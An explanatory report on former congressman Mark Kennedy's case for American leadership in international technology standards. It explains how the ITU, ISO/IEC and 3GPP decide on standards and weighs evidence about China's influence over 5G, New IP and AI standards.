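# Mark Kennedy on competing with China over international technology standards

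## Who Mark Kennedy is and how international technology standards are made

Mark Kennedy is a former Republican congressman who writes about competition between the United States and China and argues that America must lead in setting international technology standards. After a career as a retail executive, he represented Minnesota in the House of Representatives from 2001 to 2007. He later led the University of North Dakota from 2016 to 2019 and the University of Colorado system from 2019 to 2021. He now directs New York University's Development Research Institute, which studies economic development.

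Kennedy's work on standards is part of the Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition (WISC), which he has led since it began. The Wilson Center (2023), a Washington think tank chartered by Congress, launched WISC on 1 February 2023 with a multi-year gift from the Wahba Foundation. The donor, Sadek Wahba, chaired WISC's steering committee. He is also chairman of I Squared Capital, which invests in infrastructure, one of the programme's subjects. In April 2025 a team from the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency arrived at the Wilson Center. Bravender (2025) reported in *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank* that most of the staff went on leave and fellows received termination notices. WISC reopened at NYU that autumn as the Wahba Initiative for Strategic Competition, again with Wahba's money. The NYU Development Research Institute (2025) announced the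 move on 24 September. In *Strategic Competition at NYU*, Kennedy (2025) lists standards bodies alongside AI, cloud computing and 5G under one of the programme's four "pillars", which also cover infrastructure, supply chains and alliances.

### What a standard is and where its force comes from

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common level of quality or safety. A Korean phone can connect to a Swedish mast because both makers followed the same standard. Most organizations that publish standards can't enforce them. Companies follow them by choice, usually because their products otherwise wouldn't connect to anything or wouldn't sell. Some standards are set without any such organization. The Dutch institute Clingendael cites Microsoft's operating system as a de facto standard, one that prevails because a single company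 won the market.

A voluntary standard can become mandatory in practice in several ways, the simplest of which is purchasing. When a network operator or a ministry writes a standard into its tender, a supplier that does not comply cannot bid, even if no law requires the standard.

Regulation can go further by making a standard compulsory, as the EU did with the USB-C charging port. An industry consortium, the USB Implementers Forum, designed the connector, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) then adopted the specification as an international standard. The European Commission asked a European standards body for a version that fitted EU law. A 2022 directive then made the port compulsory for phones and tablets from 2024 and laptops from 2026. European law more often uses a lighter method, in which a manufacturer's product is presumed legal if it follows an approved standard,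 and the manufacturer can skip further checks.

Trade rules also give companies and governments a reason to care about what international standards bodies publish. The World Trade Organization's 1994 Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. Clingendael explains that the agreement does not make the standards binding, but it lets one government challenge another's regulation as an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that writes its own rule where an international standard exists may therefore have to defend it.

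### How the ITU, ISO and IEC, and 3GPP work

The bodies that matter most to Kennedy's subject run on quite different rules.

| | ITU | ISO and IEC | 3GPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States; companies and universities can pay to take part | One national standards organisation per country | Companies and other organisations, through seven regional or national bodies |
| Who may propose | States and paying participants | National organisations, committee secretariats and some partner bodies | Any member, but a new work item needs four supporters |
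| How they decide | Consensus; only states can vote | Ballots of national organisations | Consensus, or 71% of votes cast |
| What a chair or secretariat can influence | The route and speed of approval | The schedule, the drafts and the reading of consensus | Whether to hold a vote, and how to word it |

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has 193 member states and over 1,000 other participants. A company pays over 30,000 Swiss francs a year for full membership of one ITU sector, according to ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law. Associate status costs over 10,000 francs and gives access to only one study group, the kind of committee that does the technical work. Members start that work by sending in written contributions. Each study group organises its work into "Questions", which are defined areas of study, and a new Question opens only if several members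 commit to support it, according to ITU's *Standards development*.

The ITU calls its finished telecommunications standards Recommendations, and it approves them by one of two routes. Campos (2022), in *Decision-making and collaboration in ITU-T*, a training course for committee chairs, sets out both:

- The traditional route is for texts with policy or regulatory implications. At least 70% of the states that reply to a consultation must first allow the study group to decide. The text then passes only if no state at the meeting opposes it.
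- The alternative route is for everything else. Once a study group judges a draft mature, members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a point of substance, the draft is approved. Otherwise the experts revise it, and it goes either to a further three-week review or to the next meeting, where it fails only if two or more states object.

About 83% of approved texts go through the alternative route. Between 2010 and 2021, more than 79% of the drafts on it passed at the first call for comments, and the average draft took ten weeks. Formal votes are very rare; Campos recalls seeing the first in more than 25 years. States' power lies in their ability to hold up drafts. Under the procedure in ITU (2023), a single state at the meeting can take a draft off the alternative route by declaring that it has policy implications, and one state's opposition is enough to block a draft on the traditional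 route.

The members of ISO and the IEC are national standards organisations, one per country, rather than governments. Companies that want to influence a standard work through their national committee. Clingendael notes that most of these national organisations depend on membership fees from the private sector, so industry has strong influence here too. A country can join a committee as an observer or as a participating member, which has formal influence over the committee's standards. Under the two organisations' joint rules, a draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

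3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, is a partnership of seven standards organisations: two from Japan and one each from Europe, the United States, China, India and South Korea. A company that joins one of these organisations can take part in 3GPP directly. Under the working procedures in 3GPP (2026), each member has one vote. A large corporate group can hold several memberships through its subsidiaries, but it can cast at most 16 votes in any ballot, and at most eight through any one partner organisation.

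Chairs in all these bodies are supposed to be neutral, but most work for a company with a stake in the result. The book chapter *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) says that a chair judges whether a group has reached consensus, decides whether to put a matter to a vote, and can sometimes delay or stall a discussion. In the ITU, the chair also helps decide whether a disputed draft goes to a quick further review or waits for the next meeting. A 3GPP chair who calls a vote between two designs must put them as separate yes-or-no questions and chooses which comes first. The order can matter because members who would accept either design may approve the first one they vote on. In ISO and the IEC, the comparable position is the secretariat. For each committee, one national organisation holds this position, runs the schedule, circulates the drafts and nominates the chair.

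The rules limit these powers. ITU chairs serve at most two terms, and the assembly that appoints them must consider geographical balance. 3GPP members elect their chairs by secret ballot when there is more than one candidate, and can dismiss one with 71% of the votes cast. A 3GPP working group has a chair and up to two vice-chairs, and normally no more than two of the three may come from companies that belong to the same partner organisation. Participants have accused individual chairs of favouring their employers. In the cases the chapter examines at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core protocols, the appeal bodies found no conflict of interest. A chair can therefore influence a close contest but can do little to force through a design that most members reject.

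ISO and the IEC work on AI mainly through subcommittee 42 of their joint committee on information technology (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42). Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The ITU divides the work among several study groups. Study Group 13 covers AI in future mobile networks, under Question 20 of the ITU work programme for 2025 to 2028. Study Group 21 took over the work on AI in multimedia from the former Study Group 16. Study Group 17, which handles security, will receive the results of a new group on identity and trust for AI agents, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*.

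### How a company's idea becomes part of 5G

For example, a company might find a better way to correct errors in the signal between a phone and a mast. It applies for a patent first, because it could lose the right to one by publishing the idea. It then joins one of the partner organisations, such as ATIS in the United States or CCSA in China, and registers with 3GPP. Its engineers can take part straight away, but the company normally gains a vote in a working group only at the second face-to-face meeting it attends.

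If no current project covers the idea, the company needs a new work item. At least four members must put their names to the proposal, and 3GPP expects them to help with the drafting. A technical specification group, the level above the working groups, has to approve the proposal.

The company's engineers now submit a contribution, a numbered document that sets out the method and the case for it. Competitors submit their own. According to PYMNTS, members filed almost a million contributions between the start of work on 5G and October 2023. PYMNTS presents the choice among them as a matter of technical merit. ATIS's *Demystifying cellular patents and licensing* describes the members as often bitter competitors with opposed interests, whom the chair has to bring to an agreement. These descriptions can both be true, because members will reject a design that performs badly, but when several perform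 about equally well, each company has a commercial reason to fight for its own.

If a proposed method of error correction wins consensus in 3GPP, its text goes into a draft specification. Members can reach consensus without unanimity, as long as no important part of the membership keeps opposing the method on a point of substance. The technical specification group then approves the draft, and any later change requires a formal change request. 3GPP is not a legal entity, so its partners must convert the specification into standards of their own. The rules urge them not to change the technical content, which is how the same method ends up in the American, Chinese and European standards.

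The ITU is the last stage. Text meant for an ITU standard passes from the working group to the specification group, and then to the coordination group, where the partners sit. The partners, or companies that also belong to the ITU, can then submit it. 5G text goes to the ITU's radiocommunication sector, not the sector whose approval routes Campos describes. The radiocommunication sector had already set performance requirements for 5G under the name IMT-2020. In 2021 it published Recommendation M.2150, which lists the technologies that meet those requirements, including the 5G radio technology that companies had already developed through 3GPP.

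If every phone that follows the specification must use the method, the company's patent is a standard-essential patent. Members are supposed to declare such patents to their partner organisation as early as they can, and the partners are supposed to encourage licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. 3GPP does not set the price. The patent's owner negotiates with each phone maker, usually over its whole collection of patents, and may go to court if the talks fail. Huawei announced in 2021 that it would ask for at most $2.50 per 5G phone, so a firm selling 100 million phones would owe at most $250 million. Large patent owners often license to one another, which reduces what they pay. Companies whose designs were not chosen have to adapt their products as well as pay for licences, and Clingendael counts this double cost among the main economic reasons to lead in standards.

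### The American and Chinese ways of organising standards work

American companies choose for themselves which standards bodies to join and what to propose. Clingendael calls this a market-driven model, in which firms shape standards through their position in world markets. The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, is the country's member in ISO. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary bodies where practical instead of writing their own. The government has a larger role in the ITU, where only states can vote and the State Department leads the American delegation.

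In China, the Communist Party and the government set the direction for standards. A state agency, the Standardization Administration of China, represents the country in ISO and the IEC, and in 2021 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a national standards strategy. Clingendael describes this arrangement as "orchestration", in which public authorities set the aims and technology companies and industry consortia pursue them in the standards bodies. According to *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, the government promoted home-grown technologies for 3G and 4G to depend less on foreign ones. It now encourages Chinese companies to join and lead international standards work, in AI as well as telecommunications.

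In practice the two systems overlap. Huawei's engineers represent their company in 3GPP under the same voting caps as engineers from Ericsson or Qualcomm. The US government has also influenced 3GPP meetings. After it put Huawei on an export-control list in 2019, 3GPP chairs briefly had to open meetings with a statement on compliance with American export rules. The two sides differ more clearly in their choice of venue. Western companies prefer industry-run bodies such as 3GPP, while Chinese companies and other newcomers have made more use of the ITU.

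## Kennedy's argument that the United States must lead on standards

Kennedy traces his view of technology competition to a 2001 House vote, in his first year in Congress, on whether to keep normal trade relations with China. Keeping them meant taxing Chinese imports at the same rates as imports from most other countries. In *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race*, Kennedy (2024) says he voted to keep them, a decision he now sums up as "Oops." He voted that way because he shared a common belief of the time that digital technology would help spread democracy and capitalism, and that trade would draw China into the rules-based international order. He also found it inconceivable that innovation could flourish where the government restricted information.

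He concludes from the failure of those hopes that technology has often weakened democracy and strengthened authoritarian governments, that China intends to subvert the international rules, and that closed societies can advance technology after all. His evidence is strongest for the last conclusion. In 2021 China tested a hypersonic missile that circled the globe, and Kennedy thinks AI probably helped to guide it. In *America Must Awaken from Complacency to Win the Tech Race*, which the Wilson Center published in March 2024, he also cites an Australian study that put China ahead in 37 of 44 crucial technologies. That study counted highly cited research papers, so it measures science more than products, but Kennedy also points to China's large market shares in batteries, solar cells and telecommunications.

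Kennedy doesn't spell out how these lessons lead to standards, though the connection is easy to see. How people design technology matters more if it doesn't favour democracy by itself, and China will have its own designs to propose if it can innovate. The trade vote is weaker evidence about standards bodies. Trade did not change China's politics as Kennedy had hoped, but that is little help in predicting how a Chinese proposal will fare in a committee that works by consensus.

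### What Kennedy asks for

Kennedy first gave "Ten Steps" as a speech at Harvard in November 2024, and WISC published it the following month. The eighth step, "Lead AI Standards," is three sentences long and comes after steps on research funding, export controls and supply chains. It begins, "Global standards will either support AI systems that empower citizens or control them." Kennedy says that China has long tried to influence standards bodies such as the ITU. He concludes that America must work closely with companies and allies so that international bodies set AI standards that fit American values. He doesn't name a Chinese proposal or a committee, or say which American agency should do the work.

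He returned to the subject in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. His response, published by the Boston Global Forum as *Input for AI Action Plan* (2025), includes an item called "Influence International AI Standards". He writes that China exports a "state-controlled AI model" while the EU "imposes restrictive regulations", and that the resulting patchwork of policies could harm American competitiveness and personal freedom. He wants the United States to promote "transparent, market-driven AI standards" with allies and industry, and to align its export controls with its strategic interests. The item's only footnote links to a European Parliament page on the EU's AI Act, and he cites no source there for the claim about China.

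Criticising the EU makes Kennedy's plan harder to carry out, because many of the allies he needs are EU members. Each of the 27 member states has its own vote in the ITU, and any one of them could block a text with policy implications. European governments may agree with Washington about Chinese surveillance and still want standards that support their own AI law. Kennedy doesn't say what the United States should offer them for their support.

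In a separate item on AI safety in the same submission, Kennedy proposed that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lead independent assessments of high-risk models. The United States would then agree on "voluntary, adaptable" safety standards with other countries, researchers and companies through the institute's own consortium and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the Commerce and State Departments had launched in November 2024. China did not belong to the network, so this route would avoid the bodies where Kennedy worries about Chinese influence, but the standards would come from a group with a narrower membership than the ITU or ISO.

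Kennedy relies less on voluntary measures at home. In the same list, he calls for mandatory shutdown mechanisms in AI systems and for government power to suspend unsafe systems temporarily, much as a regulator recalls a faulty car. He doesn't explain how a compulsory American shutdown rule would fit with voluntary international standards. A company selling in several countries would need to know whether the rule and the standards described the same mechanism.

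Both government institutions have since dropped "safety" from their names. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its work on testing and voluntary standards, but the department also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kennedy's preferred channels therefore survived, and the American one's new task of resisting foreign regulation is close to his complaint about the EU.

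### The premises and the evidence for them

Kennedy never sets his case out as a formal argument. Across his texts it rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technical standards carry political values.
2. China is trying to influence the bodies that write them.
3. If the United States is absent, others will decide the outcome, to China's advantage.
4. The American government, its companies and its allies must therefore act together.

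Kennedy offers little evidence for his claim that standards carry values. In *Trusted Technology Alliances*, on his website, he writes that "Standards are power" and that protocols, privacy rules and safety frameworks shape how global platforms behave. In the March 2024 Wilson Center article, he says that China wants standards to suit a digital approach aimed at controlling users, while the United States wants technology that empowers them. He gives no example of a standard that controls or empowers users.

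Other sources support Kennedy's argument better. Chatham House, a London think tank, points to "New IP", an alternative internet that its Chinese proponents tried to standardise at the ITU in 2019. It also says that digital standards often reflect the values of the engineers behind them. The standards bodies accept part of this point. Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, writes that the IEC, ISO and ITU adopted a joint statement in Seoul in 2025 affirming that they have a decisive role in aligning new technologies with human rights.

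Kennedy still states his premise too broadly when he presents a choice between systems that empower citizens and systems that control them. A standard for how a camera network stores and shares faces can make surveillance easier or harder, but the stakes in a great deal of ordinary standards work are mainly commercial. For example, a method of correcting errors in a phone signal can be worth a fortune in royalties without empowering or controlling citizens.

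Kennedy's fullest evidence that China seeks influence predates WISC. In *Playing Offense in the Race for Technology Leadership*, Kennedy (2022) advised Congress as it prepared to merge two bills on American competitiveness. He wrote that China had taken leadership roles in international institutions and was shaping standards "from the inside". As evidence, he said that China led four of 15 "UN specialized scientific committees", against one for the United States. The number matches the UN's 15 specialised agencies, which include the ITU, but most of them, such as those for food, health and tourism, have little to do with digital standards. Even at the ITU, the head of the agency does not decide which drafts pass.

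In the later "Ten Steps", Kennedy gave no figures, only the statement about the ITU. He did not mention that an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, had led the agency since January 2023. The claim that China seeks influence there is plausible, since every large member does, including the United States. But his argument depends on the stronger claim that China is succeeding, and he never measures whether it is.

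Kennedy's evidence that the United States is absent from standard-setting comes mostly from trade policy. In 2022 he warned that the country was sitting on the sidelines and might have to follow rules that others wrote, citing two Asian trade agreements it had not joined. Under the heading "Tech standards", the Wilson Center article first praises the Biden administration for issuing the first national strategy on standards for critical and emerging technology. It then turns to digital trade, where the United States had dropped its long-standing opposition to taxes on cross-border data flows, to rules that force companies to store data locally, and to demands for their source code. Kennedy quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, who called the retreat a "win for China, plain and simple".

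Governments negotiate such terms in trade agreements, not engineers in technical committees, and an American retreat from trade talks doesn't take Qualcomm's engineers out of 3GPP. Kennedy's warning applies better to the ITU, where only states can vote. Even there, Japan, South Korea and the Europeans would still take part if the United States were absent, and a single state can stop a politically sensitive draft.

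Kennedy went further in *A Framework for Trusted Openness in the Digital Age*, an essay NYU published in October 2025. If democracies remain divided, he wrote, authoritarian standards "will spread by default". He doesn't explain why China's standards would win, when division could also lead to deadlock, several competing standards, or the wider spread of European rules.

Kennedy's call for joint action depends on these premises and on whether joint action would work. In 2022 he wanted more American engagement to counter China's "well-resourced and state led" work in technical bodies. *AI Governance & Leadership*, on his website, proposes writing AI governance requirements into trade agreements, infrastructure investments and development finance. He has also suggested a club of allied countries with shared digital rules. He leaves open how far the government should direct American companies.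 He praises market-driven standards and rejects Chinese-style control of industry, but Ericsson's American rivals may not share the same goals with one another or with Washington.

None of these works mentions ISO, the IEC or 3GPP by name, and only "Ten Steps" names the ITU. Naming them takes little space. An Asia Society memo (2025) advising the incoming Trump administration on the same subject named ISO, the ITU and 3GPP in a few lines. The omission matters because each body would need a different plan. More American diplomats could help in the ITU, but they would have no votes in 3GPP, where companies would have to send more engineers and back more proposals.

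### Market share as another route to influence

Kennedy focuses more on equipment than on standards committees. In *Securing the World's Digital Arteries*, Kennedy (2025) argues that whoever builds a country's basic digital infrastructure sets the standards for what comes later. The builder chooses the defaults, such as how people prove their identity, how payments travel and what records the system keeps. Changing those choices can be very expensive once a country has built on them, so a supplier could gain influence over standards without winning arguments in a standards body.

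His example is 5G. The United States concentrated on keeping Huawei out of its own networks, he writes, while Huawei became the default supplier for much of the developing world. He puts Huawei's global share at about a third and estimates that it approaches 50% outside America and its allies. From this he concludes that nearly 85% of the world's people use networks in which Huawei equipment is deeply embedded.

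The last figure can reach 85% only by counting both China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's population. Huawei's strength at home is weak evidence of its influence abroad, and India is on WISC's own list of countries that have banned new Huawei equipment. Older equipment may remain in Indian networks, but a market share of about half does not show that nearly everyone depends on the company.

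The list comes from a three-part series that WISC published between February and July 2024 on the "optical core", the high-capacity fibre-optic lines that carry internet traffic over long distances. Alex Botting, a WISC fellow, and Inés Jordan-Zoob, who both worked at the law firm Venable, wrote the series. In the second part, *Competing Visions for the Future of the Internet* (2024), they argue that market dominance gives authoritarian governments a way to spread their model of internet governance. Botting and Jordan-Zoob describe that model as censorship, controlled access and rules that keep data inside the country.

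The argument starts with price. State support lets Chinese suppliers underbid their competitors and win contracts in poorer countries, where demand is growing fastest. Western companies then lose sales, and some leave the market. Botting and Jordan-Zoob report that Chinese banks lent Huawei over $14 billion for 99 projects between 1997 and 2019, an average of about $140 million each. They also cite a 2015 roadmap for China's industrial strategy, which aimed for 40% of the international market in mobile equipment and 60% in optical equipment by 2025. They wrote before that deadline, so their figures don't show whether China met these targets.

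These figures support the claim that the Chinese state helped its companies sell abroad. The claim that those sales influence how the buying countries govern has less support. Botting and Jordan-Zoob point to Chinese laws that oblige companies to assist state intelligence work and to report software flaws to the government, possibly before a fix exists. Such laws are a good reason to worry about spying and sabotage, but they don't make a country that buys Chinese equipment censor its own internet. Botting and Jordan-Zoob also don't compare the policies of countries that bought the equipment with those of countries that did not.

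The article never mentions seats on standards committees, so it doesn't compare them with market share. The two may be connected, since a company with large sales can afford to send more engineers to meetings. But Huawei's 5G radios follow the same 3GPP specifications as Ericsson's, so selling more of them doesn't change the standard. Kennedy's point about defaults is strongest for the choices that a specification leaves to the supplier or the operator.

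The third part lists 18 steps governments can take to protect undersea cables. Botting and Jordan-Zoob (2024), in *How the US and its Partners can Ensure the World's Data Super-Highways*, say that Chinese suppliers often undercut trusted ones by 30% or more. They want cheaper finance for the trusted suppliers, enough to narrow the price gap without matching China dollar for dollar. They also want a government tracker to alert those suppliers to foreign tenders.

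Standards are a small part of the plan. The paper cites the security standards of the International Cable Protection Committee, a forum of cable owners and some governments. It recommends that Washington set further guidelines through the G7, the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan) and a smaller telecommunications coalition. It also suggests that American officials consider encryption when they review licences for new cables, which would give operators a reason to adopt it. The paper makes no proposals for the ITU, ISO or 3GPP, and it describes a United Nations agreement to protect cables in wartime as unlikely.

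Kennedy's own remedy in the 2025 essay is similar. He wants America to share the financial risk of new networks, but he adds that it should also help partner countries develop their own ability to set standards. Those countries have votes in the ITU, and many have them in ISO too. If the help worked, they could judge Chinese and American proposals for themselves, and they might not always choose the American one.

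## How much influence China has in the standards bodies

China does far more international standards work than it did when Kennedy cast his trade vote in 2001, and neither side of the American debate denies this. The two sides disagree about how often that work changes the standards that companies use. Most of the detailed counts date from 2021 and 2022, and they differ considerably among the ITU, ISO and 3GPP.

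### China's national standards strategy

China first tried to promote its own standards. Exovera's *A New "Great Game"?* (2022), a study that Congress ordered and NIST commissioned from a subsidiary of an American defence contractor, describes two failures from the mid-2000s, a Chinese alternative to Wi-Fi and a rival to the DVD. The government then put more effort into international bodies. In a 2013 plan for the "internet of things" (everyday objects with network connections), it told agencies to submit proposals abroad and fight for leadership posts.

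The best-known part of the strategy, a research project called China Standards 2035, began in 2018. Exovera treats the 2021 national standards strategy as the project's culmination. But in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) say the project's recommendations set off infighting in the bureaucracy and that the government never fully adopted them. The 2021 strategy aims for 85% alignment between domestic and international standards, which Sheehan and Feldgoise consider unrealistic for now. China could move towards that target by getting its own standards adopted abroad or by adopting international ones, and Clingendael describes the aim as conversion in both directions.

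Chinese officials judge progress largely by numbers, such as posts held and projects led. Some local governments pay companies that help write standards, and pay more for international ones. Exovera also found that officials encourage companies to split their submissions, which inflates the totals. China's national standards agency reported in November 2025 that the country had led the development of 1,079 international standards under its latest five-year plan, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Companies that earn money for each proposal have a reason to file weak ones, so raw counts probably overstate China's influence.

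### The ITU

Exovera followed Chinese and American participation in the ITU and ISO for about a decade.

| What Exovera counted | Years | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, universities and other members of the ITU | 2012 to 2022 | 16 to 106 | 114 to 118 |
| Share of contributions to the ITU's telecommunications study groups | 2012 to 2021 | 29% to 53% | About 10% throughout |
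| ISO committee secretariats | 2012 to 2022 | 51 to 76 | 119 to 92 |
| Leaders of ISO working groups | 2012 to 2021 | 75 to 226 | 534 to 421 |

China's lead in the ITU is largest where nothing limits the number of places. Any member can send in contributions, and a study group can have many vice-chairs. China had about one vice-chair in each group, but it held only two of the 11 chairs between 2017 and 2021 and one in the following period. It did much better among rapporteurs, who run the work on each Question. Of the 81 Questions open between 2017 and 2021, 56 had a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur. *Standardizing the Future*, a survey for the Atlantic Council (Neaher, Bray and colleagues, 2021), put China's share of all rapporteurs at 28%, against 4% for the United States. The two figures are compatible because a Question can have several rapporteurs. American organisations once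 had the most rapporteurs, with 60 between 2001 and 2004 by SESEC's count.

Exovera also found that the ITU formally rejected two of 2,766 planned texts between 2017 and 2022, neither of them Chinese. It concludes that China gets more standards approved simply by taking part in more projects. That is probably right, although the ITU records abandoned projects separately, so a low rejection rate doesn't mean that every proposal succeeds. The low rate also means that approval is easy to get. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that many companies have stopped taking part in the ITU's telecommunications standards work or following its standards, partly because of the large number of weak Chinese proposals.

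A prominent post in a standards body can carry little influence, as the work on 5G shows. In 2015 and 2016, a Huawei employee chaired the focus group that prepared the 5G work of the ITU's telecommunications sector, and no American company had a leadership role in the group. AT&T led the parallel group in the radiocommunication sector, and no Chinese company was among that group's leaders. It was the radiocommunication sector that later recognised the 5G radio technology from 3GPP.

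Elections for the ITU's top posts have not borne out the worst fears of China's critics. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, was secretary-general from 2015 to 2022. In *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union*, the Heritage Foundation accuses him of endorsing the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and of hiring more Chinese staff. In 2022 the member states chose an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed him. She beat a Russian former deputy minister by 139 votes to 25. In November 2026 she won a second term unopposed, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

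The other four posts went to candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, writes that democracies now control the ITU's leadership, though one of the five leaders is from Bahrain, a monarchy. China and the United States both won seats on the ITU Council, which controls the budget, and on the board that settles disputes over radio frequencies. American candidates can evidently win these elections even when American companies write few of the ITU's standards.

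### ISO and the IEC

China's rise in ISO has been slower. In July 2022 it held 76 secretariats, a tenth of the total, while the United States held 92. Sheehan and Feldgoise rank it sixth for secretariats in 2021, although it took part in 668 committees, up from 465 in 2005. Exovera reports that the vast majority of industry experts think the rules of ISO and the IEC can stop any one country from gaining outsized influence across either organisation.

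A country can still do well in a single field. In 2013 China proposed that the joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology study smart cities, which use sensors and data to run services such as transport. The committee agreed and appointed Chinese leaders to the study group. Two years later, at a meeting in Beijing, it voted to create a permanent working group, whose convenors and secretaries were all Chinese up to 2022.

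Chinese engineers also wrote a reference architecture for the internet of things, though they didn't formally lead the group working on it. The document names the parts of such a system and describes how they fit together. Exovera thinks counting such documents understates their importance, because later standards build on their terms. That's reasonable, but a shared vocabulary doesn't oblige anyone to buy Chinese products or copy Chinese policy.

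### 3GPP and the patents behind 5G

3GPP is a better test of technical influence because phone makers and operators use its specifications. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, compared companies by their contributions. In data from 2019, Huawei had filed 19,473 contributions on 5G and Ericsson 15,072. 3GPP approved 30% of Huawei's and 34% of Ericsson's. Huawei therefore filed 29% more contributions than Ericsson but had only about 14% more approved.

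Leadership posts were split fairly evenly. In the groups that design the overall 5G system, companies that ITIF linked to China had held 11 chairs and 26 vice-chairs since 2011, while those it linked to the United States had held 5 chairs and 50 vice-chairs. ITIF assigned subsidiaries to their parent company's country because many firms join through a European branch.

Defense One's *China Wants to Write the Tech Rules for 5G* (2021) quotes experts who accuse Beijing of stacking bodies such as 3GPP. Neaher and colleagues found that 19% of 3GPP's voting members were Chinese and 13% were American. But a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, so if everyone voted, a united Chinese bloc could neither pass nor block a design without other members' support.

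Newer figures show that Chinese companies have kept their strong position. LexisNexis (2026), a data company, ranks the leading owners of 5G patents. Its top ten, republished by Content Engine in *LexisNexis Report Shows Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* (2026), includes five Chinese companies and one American. Huawei ranks first in the number of patent families (groups of patents on the same invention) and in contributions to 3GPP. MLex (2026), a news service with the same owner as LexisNexis, reports that Qualcomm ranks above Huawei on an index of patent quality, which uses citations and the number of countries a patent covers. Some smaller Chinese owners fall further, such as Oppo, which ranks eighth by number of patent families and 13th by quality.

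### Why the counts disagree

The choice of measure explains most of the disagreement. Exovera mainly counted participation, which shows how hard China is trying. Neaher and colleagues counted the votes each country had, as of July 2021, in the bodies that give final approval in 39 standards organisations. They found that the United States had at least half the votes in 11 of them, while none of the other eight countries they studied had half in any. But their survey gives a specialist body for memory cards the same weight as 3GPP. Counting votes also can't reveal any difference in influence between China and the United States in the ITU or ISO, where each has one vote. The Atlantic Council published the survey in partnership with the American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes the American technology industry.

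The number of contributions is a poor measure of influence because contributions range from a new radio design to a small correction, and several companies may rewrite a proposal before 3GPP accepts it. The number of leadership posts is also a poor measure because a chair can rarely force a design on members who disagree.

Patent counts are even less reliable. LexisNexis starts from patents that their owners have declared to ETSI, the European standards institute, as possibly essential to a standard. A phone maker or a court may later find that the standard doesn't require a declared patent. Royalties come closer to measuring value. According to ITIF, Qualcomm could have charged up to $16.25 per handset on 2017 figures, several times Huawei's later maximum of $2.50.

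ITIF argues that Huawei's influence is no greater than one would expect from the size of its business. In 2021 Huawei had 31% of the telecommunications equipment market and scored 22.9% on ITIF's measure of approved contributions. That comparison assumes that Huawei won its market share fairly. Botting and Jordan-Zoob say that state support helped Huawei win contracts, and if they are right, the same support may also have helped pay for its standards work.

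### The "New IP" proposal

New IP, the alternative internet proposed at the ITU in 2019, is the strongest example for Kennedy's claim that standards carry political values. Huawei, state-owned operators and China's industry ministry backed it. Under the present Internet Protocol, each packet of data has an address, and networks pass the packet along as best they can, without guaranteeing when it will arrive. New IP's supporters wanted the basic design of networks to include guaranteed delivery times, connections between many kinds of address, and identity checks. They argued that remote surgery and holographic calls would need this. They asked the ITU to start a long programme of work and did not present a finished standard.

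Critics saw that a network that checks who is sending data, so that it can give a surgeon priority, could also cut off a dissident. *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will* (Tews and Hogg, 2025), an American Enterprise Institute article, describes a system that would attach people's identity to everything they did online. Whether the system would have worked that way depended on details the engineers had not settled, and on the governments and operators that ran it.

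Western governments and the Internet Engineering Task Force opposed the plan. The task force told the ITU in 2020 that it saw no need to replace the existing protocols and that engineers could extend them instead. It also warned that a second system might not work with the first. Without agreement to begin the work, the plan never reached a vote on a standard. Tews and Hogg say China shelved it, but *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA*, published by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab in September 2025, says it lingers in the ITU's study groups. Both accounts are partly right. The original plan failed, but its supporters moved some of the ideas into later proposals with other names, such as "future vertical communications networks".

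The argument over the ITU's role in the internet has continued. Before the 2026 conference that re-elected Bogdan-Martin, states submitted proposals on internet identifiers and networks that use the Internet Protocol. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open internet, opposed giving the ITU a larger role. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the ITU's closing announcement didn't explain how states had settled the matter. New IP is good evidence that Chinese organisations will propose political changes in technical language, but it also shows that determined opponents can easily stop them.

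### China's part in AI standards

In 2020 China set out its plans for AI standards in guidelines that, according to Exovera, called for an initial set of national standards by 2023, covering uses such as manufacturing, transport, finance and security. China's position in the international committees is mixed. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat of subcommittee 42, the main ISO/IEC group on AI. But the subcommittee's first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei when he took the post, and the subcommittee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. Neaher and colleagues studied 11 subcommittees of the same ISO/IEC joint committee that deal with emerging technologies, including AI. They found that in 2021 the United States ran 45% of the secretariats and China ran none.

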